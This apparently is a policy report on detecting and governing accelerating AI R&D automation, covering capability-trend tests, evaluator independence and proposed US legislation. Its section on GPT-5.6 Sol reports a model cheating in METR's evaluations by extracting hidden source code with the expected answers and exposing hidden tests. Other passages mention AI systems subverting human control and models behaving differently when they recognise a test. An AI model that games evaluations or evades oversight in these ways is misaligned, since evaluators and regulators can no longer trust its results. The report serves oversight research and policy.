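To **measure progress**, the researchers chose the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. The index combines scores from many tests into a single scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score has no meaning on its own, but a steeper rise in scores means faster progress. Epoch AI can also add harder tests as models master the old ones. The researchers considered METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete, but METR's test set contained few tasks that the best models still failed.

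The **baseline**, r₀, is the slope of a line fitted to a company's past scores. The researchers suggest using scores from either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. The period has to stay fixed because a moving baseline would rise with any steady acceleration, so a break might never show. The longer period is impractical on this index because Epoch AI's data goes back only to December 2021, and Epoch advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

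**Look for a break.** The rate of improvement for a company's newest leading model is

**rₙ = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁) ÷ (tₙ − tₙ₋₁)**

where C is a model's score, t is its release date and n − 1 is the company's previous leading model. The company has crossed the threshold if rₙ is at least five times r₀ and the two releases are at least three months apart. If it releases models more often than that, the comparison uses an earlier leading model.

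The researchers tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 on it 134 days earlier. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, compared with a baseline of 16.4 between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Progress was therefore 2.66 times as fast as the baseline, which is more than double but well short of five times.

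The measured speedup depends heavily on the index and the baseline. On Epoch AI's public scores, Claude Fable 5 gained 7.5 points over Claude Opus 4.6 in 124 days, or 22 points a year. That is 1.4 times the baseline rate if the baseline again runs from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 3.7 times the trend of 6 points a year that Epoch reports for models that don't reason step by step before answering. A statute would have to name the index and the baseline period, or companies would argue over both.

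To apply the test, an auditor would need:

- scores for every leading model, including unreleased ones, from the same tests and with the same tools and computing allowance;
- the date on which each model finished training;
- the computing power that the company used for training and experiments;
- scores on tests of AI research skills, to see whether these are also improving faster.

### How long a doubling takes to show

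Epoch found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. If 15 is the baseline, a doubling would be 30 points a year and the proposed floor would be 75.

Suppose the best model from Linden, an invented developer, scores 165 on 1 January. By 1 July, its best should score 172.5 at the baseline rate and 180 at double that rate. But each score could be wrong by about 3 points either way, which is typical of Epoch's 90% ranges for recent leading models. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores could be wrong by about 4.2 points (3 × √2). Linden might therefore appear to score 176.7 in July at the baseline rate, or 175.8 at double the rate, so an official still couldn't reliably tell the two rates apart after six months.

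The table shows how long the official would have to wait for a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real acceleration.

| Error in each score | Time to confirm a doubling | Time to confirm five times the trend |
|---|---:|---:|
| ±2 points | 4.5 months | 1.1 months |
| ±3 points | 6.8 months | 1.7 months |
| ±5 points | 11.3 months | 2.8 months |

The proposed floor is therefore easy to measure within its three-month period, but a doubling usually isn't. By the time the official could confirm a doubling with an error of 3 points, Linden would have made almost 14 months of normal progress.

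Epoch's forecast gives a similar delay. Its trend line stood at 162 on 9 June 2026 and was rising by about 14 points a year. If that rate had doubled that day, the line would have reached about 174 by 12 November, which is the top of Epoch's 90% range for a new leading model on the old trend. So a typical new model would have taken five months to stand out from the old trend, and one slightly below the new trend would have taken longer.

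More scores reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it. METR had Anthropic's internal data and about a year of faster progress to study, but it still couldn't determine whether the rate of progress had doubled.

Old scores can also change, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 points in September and 166 in October, a difference equal to almost seven weeks of normal progress. An auditor should therefore calculate the baseline and the new scores from the same edition of the index.

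### A faster trend with another cause

A trend break doesn't show that AI caused it. One has already happened without any finding that AI was automating research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to past scores and checked how well each one predicted later scores. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Epoch links the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, along with more training by trial and error and more computing power for each answer.

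A doubling test with a pre-2024 baseline could have raised an alarm over this speedup. The proposed floor of five times the trend would not have, since progress was only two to three times the trend. The reasoning models also brought a one-off jump in scores, which can look like a lasting change in speed when only two models are compared. If a new technique added 5 points once and Linden's two models were three months apart, Linden would appear to gain an extra 20 points a year. Checking a third model before imposing costly duties would help catch this mistake.

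Extra computing power can have the same effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a developer that divides its computers between customers, safety research and research on more capable models. One version of the model assumes that quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles the pace of progress. Under that assumption, if Linden raised the share of its computers used for that research from 15% to 60%, it would double its pace without automating anything more. Gradual growth in computing power matters less, because it is already part of the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

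An auditor who saw Linden's computing records could spot the change in share. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also argues that the cause of faster progress may not matter, because faster progress brings other dangers, such as cyberattacks, sooner. That is a persuasive reason for a notice or an examination, and for tighter security around the weights. It is a weaker reason for safeguards against AI agents sabotaging the research they carry out, because those safeguards would do little good if people were still doing most of the work.

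### Hidden models and late answers

Public scores leave out models that a company keeps for itself. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the public index with a score of 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That score was within a point of Epoch's existing trend, so public models showed no new break from the trend, even though METR found that Anthropic's own index was rising at nearly double its earlier rate.

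A company could also hide an acceleration by waiting. If Linden improved at five times the trend for three months, it would gain 18.75 points and reach the proposed floor. If it then held the model back for three more months, the gain would appear to have taken six months, and the rate would appear to be only 2.5 times the trend. Using the date when training finished prevents this, but the company would have to disclose that date and allow someone to check it.

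The baseline probably includes some help from AI, since programmers were already using AI tools in 2024. If this help made progress 20% faster, only 12.5 of the 15 points a year would have happened without it. Double the rate without AI would then be 25 points a year, so a threshold of 30 would be reached too late. Nobody has measured how much AI actually sped up progress. A fixed baseline at least keeps the error from growing as AI takes over more of the work, and the government could lower r₀ if better evidence appeared.

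The hardest problem to fix is that the test measures past progress. The newest model's score reflects research done before that model could help, so the next gain may be larger. In the full-speed scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to outperforming top human experts in about 18 months, and covers the second half of that distance in the last three months. Acceleration this steep would be quicker to detect than a doubling, but a government that waited three months for confirmation before drafting safeguards could still miss the whole final stage.

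High scores also don't prove that a model can do research. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, a gap equal to almost five months of normal progress. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that led Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Leading indicators

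The trend test is a lagging indicator, meaning it shows a change in the rate of progress only after the change has happened. Leading indicators change before the rate of progress does, and they mostly measure what goes into research, such as how much of the work AI does.

Measures of AI use can rise very quickly without much effect on research results. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month by October 2026. At that pace, use grows eightfold in three months, while the index normally rises by less than four points. Some of the extra use may be wasted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its current pace.

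The share of research that AI leads, which Anthropic tracks, has a similar weakness. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from how much research it produces with a given amount of computing power. If only the share rises, the company spreads the same computers over more tasks, while the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress if only efficiency rises. Runaway progress needs both to rise, so a notice to the government should include both figures.

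*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes further measures, including how researchers divide their time and how many incidents occur in which AI systems subvert human control. Such an incident can justify sending in examiners even if progress hasn't sped up. Another measure is the share of research spending that goes on capital, such as computers, which should rise if machines replace staff.

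A government would ideally know how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's index made research more than 15% more productive. It roughly calculates that recent gains were at most 9% per point, even with a generous assumption about how much AI helps. But the paper has almost no direct evidence on this relationship, so the figure is far too uncertain to trigger an order.

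The indicators suit different rungs:

| Indicator | Timing | What could mislead the government | Suitable rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' spending on AI agents | Leading | Wasteful use | Notice |
| Share of research that AI leads | Leading | The company's own ratings; too little computing power to benefit | Notice |
| Researchers' time and capital share of spending | Leading | Changes in hiring or chip prices | Notice |
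| AI systems subverting human control | Leading | Incidents that nobody detects | Outside examination |
| Internal scores that suggest a doubling | Lagging | A one-off jump; more computing power | Outside examination |
| One extra year of progress within 12 months, with evidence that AI caused it | Lagging | A poor baseline | Mandatory safeguards |
| Five times the trend for three months | Lagging | Delayed release dates | Mandatory safeguards |

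The measures in the first three rows are easy to report, but the companies hold nearly all the data. A law would have to require companies to report the figures every month or quarter and let officials compare them with records such as computing logs. It could set low thresholds for notice.

The government can also prepare mandatory safeguards before it has the result of the trend test. If Linden's notice showed a sharp rise in AI-led research in January, examiners could agree in February on which safeguards would apply and check that they worked. If the trend test then confirmed the acceleration in July, Linden could switch on the safeguards that day.

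## Who should decide that a threshold has been crossed?

A developer can test its own models faster than anyone else can, but a body that it does not choose or pay should be able to overrule its conclusion. Test results rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and experts with the same data can disagree, so a law that attaches duties to the threshold has to specify whose judgment counts.

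### One model, three answers

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. But METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in others its interim submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests.

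The time horizon depended on how METR scored those runs. The last column shows how an official would read each result if a law had set a threshold at 40 hours:

| Cheating runs | Estimate | 95% range | Has the model crossed 40 hours? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | No, though the range just reaches 40 |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Probably, but the range starts far below 40 |
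| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes, but the tests aren't reliable at this length |

Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures makes some sense, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it may have cheated simply because that was quicker. Excluding the runs avoids having to judge whether the model could do the task, but removes all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes treats finding the answers as doing the work, although breaking into a grading system is also a worrying ability.

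METR considered none of the three figures robust. The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so METR would have very few tasks for testing whether a model had crossed a 40-hour threshold.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, because the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of the best existing ones. This judgement is reasonable, but it rests partly on the company's own data. A law could prevent an argument over which row to use by specifying in advance how to score cheating, but that wouldn't make the resulting number meaningful.

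METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the assessment as robust formal oversight.

### Four possible deciders

| | The company | An auditor it hires | An evaluator the state assigns or licenses | A government institute |
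|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Complete | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the law or contract allows | Whatever the law requires or companies grant, plus classified information |
| Expertise | Best knowledge of its own model | Varies | Varies, but the state can set a minimum | Strong on national security; has to compete with companies for staff |
| Independence | None | Weak, because the client can hire someone else | Stronger if the state also chooses and pays | Independent of the company, but not of politicians |
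| Speed | Hours or days | Weeks or months | Weeks, unless already inside the company | Weeks or months |
| Cost to the decider of wrongly saying "crossed" | Delayed research and sales | Perhaps a lost client | Small, unless it depends on the company for work | Small, apart from political pressure |
| Cost to the decider of wrongly saying "not crossed" | Part of the damage | Reputation and possible lawsuits | Reputation and perhaps its licence | Public blame |

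The last two rows can produce a disagreement even when everyone is honest. Let p be the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, F the cost of wrongly saying that it has, and M the cost of wrongly saying that it hasn't. Saying "crossed" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and saying "not crossed" has an expected cost of p × M. The first is lower when

**p > F ÷ (F + M)**

Suppose that wrongly deciding a threshold has been crossed would cost Willow, an invented developer, $300 million in delayed research. Wrongly deciding it has not been crossed would cause $5.7 billion in harm, of which Willow would pay $600 million. Answering "crossed" gives society the lower expected loss once the probability that the threshold has been crossed exceeds 300 ÷ 6,000, or 5%. For Willow alone, that probability must exceed 300 ÷ 900, or 33%. At a probability of 20%, an evaluator that considers everyone's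 losses would therefore answer "crossed", while Willow would answer "not crossed" if it considered only its own.

A company can build some independence into its own decisions. OpenAI's safety committee twice formally requested a delay to a model, according to testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, quoted by the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026). Kolter said the company didn't push back. The campaign adds that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted.

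A hired auditor has a financial conflict of interest, and declining a fee doesn't entirely remove it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies have given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they bill for model use. METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators spent the credits on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

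A state can avoid this dependence by charging every developer a fee and choosing the evaluators itself. A developer then can't punish an evaluator for an unwelcome finding by hiring someone else. But the state has to keep checking for conflicts of interest. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes how the US government's AI safety institute, since renamed CAISI, chose the company to test models that developers volunteered. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale, which gave one developer a large stake in a company that might evaluate its rivals. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and The Next Web reports that Europe appointed 60 experts in June 2026. Some US federal bills would license private verifiers.

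Government institutes have already tested models early, but at the companies' invitation. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given the American and British institutes early versions of its o3 model to test its cyber and biological abilities. An institute can also use classified information about real attackers, and it may not want the company to see that information. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google couldn't see an evaluator's test prompts. However, an institute's judgement may shift with the government's priorities.

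Changing who decides would not make the tests much better. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much from a result beyond the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, says evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

### California's verifiers and auditors

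California enacted two laws in September 2026 on who may check AI systems. Neither gives the checker power to decide that a model has crossed a threshold.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines these as AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing a model's risks and identifying suitable methods for doing so. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider their staff's expertise and their independence from the companies they assess, and must create a procedure for suspending organisations it has designated. Verification organisations can charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

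A verifier has to report to the agency and the legislature each year on its methods, funding and governance, but not on what it found at any particular developer.

Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and they gain little if they do. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill offered certified developers much more, first a defence to liability for injuries and property damage, and later a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Either would have given developers a stronger reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The final version largely removes both incentives.

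The enacted law also leaves the standards more open, because it has no commission to write them. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version in which a new commission would have written minimum compliance standards and more advanced safety standards.

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must submit their operating procedure and any certifications, but the agency doesn't have to test their competence before registering them. Registration is therefore closer to a public directory than a licence, although the agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor that breaks the rules.

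Registered auditors can't check their own work or have an interest that would impair their independence. The people conducting an audit can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of these rules would have banned them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards.

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the developer. The auditor must state whether the developer followed the internal safety protocols within the audit's scope and describe any important gaps in the auditor's access. The report could be very useful to a developer that wants to find its own mistakes, but AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to send it to the state. Unlike the Illinois law, AB 1405 also doesn't require developers to commission an audit.

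### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who already works inside a company can respond much faster than one who has to negotiate access first. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit such "embedded" evaluators and give them access like an employee's. By early December, each company had signed some up, though on quite different terms.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez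 Anthropic*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public without revealing what they cover.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, needs approval to publish. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator even though the two already ran a joint business group. Evaluators had argued in an open letter against combining the roles of evaluator and business partner.

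A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

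OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can talk to, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). It can withhold information for security, commercial or technical reasons, but not simply because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

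The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of employee-level access. He also points out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which a government would most need to know before relying on them.

OpenAI's employees may also be reluctant to talk. The company dismissed three safety researchers in October, and two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

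Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its practices. METR can publish its disagreement, but Anthropic still decides whether its models have crossed a threshold.

### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

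Aircraft certification shows what can happen when a regulator delegates decisions to a company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees make many of the decisions about whether a design meets its rules. Boeing paid and managed the employees who did this work on the 737 MAX. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

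Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they didn't.

A House committee found that a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a 2012 simulator test and considered the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

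The crashes and the grounding that followed cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Making a company pay for its mistakes therefore doesn't guarantee that it will avoid them, especially if its managers face a deadline and think a disaster is unlikely.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers' employees can still act for the FAA, but the agency must approve them individually, and the company may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems like MCAS. The FAA must also review certain critical design features and the assumptions behind them before delegating the related findings. In 2024, an expert panel created under the Act reported that the way Boeing was organised still made it possible to retaliate against these employees.

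An AI law could give similar protection to the staff who test models. It could also require a developer to report any important change made after a test, such as giving the model new research tools, so that officials don't rely on results for a weaker version.

The comparison has limits. The FAA already had the power to certify aircraft, and detailed standards for certifying them, before it delegated any of that power. No American agency has comparable power over frontier models, and nobody has comparable standards for them. A certified aircraft design also changes slowly, while a developer may replace a model within months. Unlike aircraft, AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

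### Who must act during a disagreement?

In the United States, the company's view prevails by default. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February Risk Report and said the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem, METR thought, was that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. No law required Anthropic to do anything while the two disagreed.

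The 737 MAX shows the danger of such a default. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix it. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months later. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA at first said it had no basis to ground it, then did so two days after China.

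But a law that always imposed the stricter view would let one mistaken evaluator shut down a company's research, so the default should depend on the safeguard. Suppose an evaluator says that Willow's model has crossed the threshold, and Willow disagrees. Extra logging and tighter access would cost Willow $100,000 a week if they were needless, and going without them would cost the public $4.9 million a week if the evaluator was right. By the earlier formula, they are worth imposing if there is more than a 2% chance that the evaluator is right. A halt might cost $50 million a week if it was needless and save $50 million a week if it wasn't, so it would be worth imposing only if that chance was above 50%.

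A workable rule would make the cheap safeguards compulsory as soon as a state-approved evaluator gave written reasons for thinking a threshold had been crossed. Willow would have ten days to answer, and a government institute would decide within another ten. Willow could continue its research in the meantime, unless the institute found an urgent danger and ordered a halt of up to seven days. The institute would have to justify the halt again each time it renewed it. If the institute missed its deadline for deciding, the cheap safeguards would stay in place.

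If Willow thinks its model has crossed the threshold and the evaluator doesn't, Willow's finding should be enough to start the less burdensome safeguards. Willow has little reason to exaggerate a finding that slows its research.

The rule also has to cover evidence that a company might withhold from an institute, such as the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's public assessment. A company should be able to keep trade secrets from the public, but if it refuses to show them to the institute in confidence, the institute should assume that they support the evaluator's conclusion.

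## Which proposals would put a public floor under company thresholds?

Several proposals in Washington would let AI developers keep writing their own frameworks but add a public floor, a government minimum for every framework. The two most detailed are the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, and an August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Congress had passed neither by early December.

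### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), most powers go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and duties grow with the size of the company:

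| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model it deploys; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; summarise risks from internal use every three months |
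| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion in the same period | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is adequate |

The framework has nine headings, close to California's ten, and the developer still chooses its own risk thresholds. Under a new provision, the Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. These could include a maximum threshold level or a minimum security level. No American state law sets either.

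However, the clause requiring developers to publish and follow a framework lists the nine headings but doesn't mention the Under Secretary's requirements. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says frameworks must meet those requirements, and a court might read the bill that way. But the fines apply to violations of the section containing the headings, so a developer with a weak framework could argue that it had complied by covering all nine. Adding one sentence to the bill would make clear whether frameworks must also meet the Under Secretary's requirements.

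The annual audit covers compliance and is similar to Illinois's. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, which resolves the problem of how to count violations under California's law. A company that ignored a safeguard for 90 days could owe up to $90 million.

A very large developer must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. This verifier reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and its work includes models that the company uses only internally. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will correct any weakness. The verifier then has seven days to say whether the plan is adequate, and the government receives its opinion by day 30.

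The verifier must also send a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that new capabilities have made an earlier favourable finding invalid. This is the bill's closest equivalent to a duty triggered by a model crossing a threshold, though the trigger is the verifier's judgement rather than the company's own threshold.

The bill defines mitigation as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and $40 billion in catastrophic harm would pass, even if a safeguard costing $1 billion would halve the harm. The test would be especially loose for automated AI research, where supporters can claim almost unlimited benefits from later models.

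Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct. The Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to be unsafe, but developers would still choose and pay their verifiers.

The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing before the department. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed with a new finding. Breaking an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to up to ten years in prison.

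Unless it says otherwise, an order also covers any later model trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the order by having the restricted model train its successor. But automated research would justify an order only if it threatened to cause one of the catastrophic harms listed in the bill, for instance through loss of control. The bill uses California's list of these harms and adds cyber weapons.

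No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have prevented the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, because the Commerce Department based those restrictions on the danger that foreign military-intelligence users would obtain the models.

The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The text does not delay this ban until the federal rules are ready, and developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress to keep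 state laws in force until their replacements were ready.

### Trahan's November revisions

In November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, and to submit to audits of it.

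The last change fills the July bill's largest gap on automated research. Developers now have to report on their internal use of AI only as a source of catastrophic risk, so a company that sees no such risk could disclose very little about how much of its research AI does.

The change to state law matters because California may go further. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state, not companies, should set baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They include independent testing, emergency shutdowns and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The July bill would clearly block the testing and any new reporting duties. The cap fits less obviously under the bill's three headings, so companies and the state would probably go to court over it. Under the revised rule, they would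 argue over which law was stricter, which is hard to judge when one has tougher audits and the other larger fines.

### The ARI blueprint

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue requirement, so it would include a laboratory that sold nothing and used its model only for research. The framework and audit duties in the FRONTIER Act would not apply to such a laboratory.

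Each framework would have to address five dangers, including automated AI R&D. For each danger, the developer would specify how it tests, the threshold at which it must respond, the conditions for stopping, and the point at which it would be required to notify federal authorities.

The regulator would set minimum standards and update them on a fixed cycle, drawing on companies' practices, government analysis and independent research. It could require more than current industry practice. No update could reduce the public's margin of safety, but the regulator could still drop a technical rule that better science had made unnecessary.

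ARI separates checking compliance from judging adequacy. Government examiners would do both at first. If enough good accredited private verifiers appeared, they could take over much of the compliance work, with their fees paid through a fund run by the regulator. The government would always judge adequacy itself. ARI also opposes immunity for private verifiers once the public depends on their work, the reverse of the FRONTIER Act's approach.

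#### Reports on automated research

Automated AI R&D would have its own reporting system, modelled on the reports that publicly traded companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Every quarter, a developer would report confidentially on measures such as the share of its computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of AI-produced work that a human examined. It would also have to show that its human reviewers had enough time, information and authority to intervene.

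If automation changed materially between these reports, the developer would have to file another within four business days of discovering the change, listing any safeguards in its framework that the change had activated. A truthful disclosure could never by itself lead to a penalty. This addresses one reason for companies to keep quiet, although a disclosure could still bring in examiners.

ARI leaves "material" for later rules to define. Suppose AI's share of a company's research computing rises by two percentage points a week. If only a ten-point jump counts as material and the company compares each week with the last, it never has to make a special filing, even though the share rises by 26 points in a quarter. The rule should measure the change since the last quarterly report.

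#### Emergency orders that expire in 72 hours

Under the blueprint, senior officials could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To grant the extension, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but would lapse if the court took too long.

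A company that received a mistaken order would therefore reach a judge much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, which allows almost no court review until the order becomes final. But officials would have three days to turn early test results into a court filing, possibly about a model they had just learned of. The quarterly reports would help, because officials would already know what the company was doing.

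### The Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). The government could block some releases, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published any text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

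A duty of care, like negligence law, can cover dangers that no framework mentions, but it doesn't set a precise limit for developers. A power to block releases wouldn't affect research inside the company.

In the House, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The proposal is an outline and has no statutory text yet.

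*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would instead replace company thresholds. Within six months, federal agencies would publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would be modeled on the Department of Energy's classification of nuclear facilities. Every developer would face the same levels, but the agencies would have to write all the levels and safeguards themselves.

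### What the developers propose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI. Anthropic has gone furthest, showing members of Congress a private draft bill in October.

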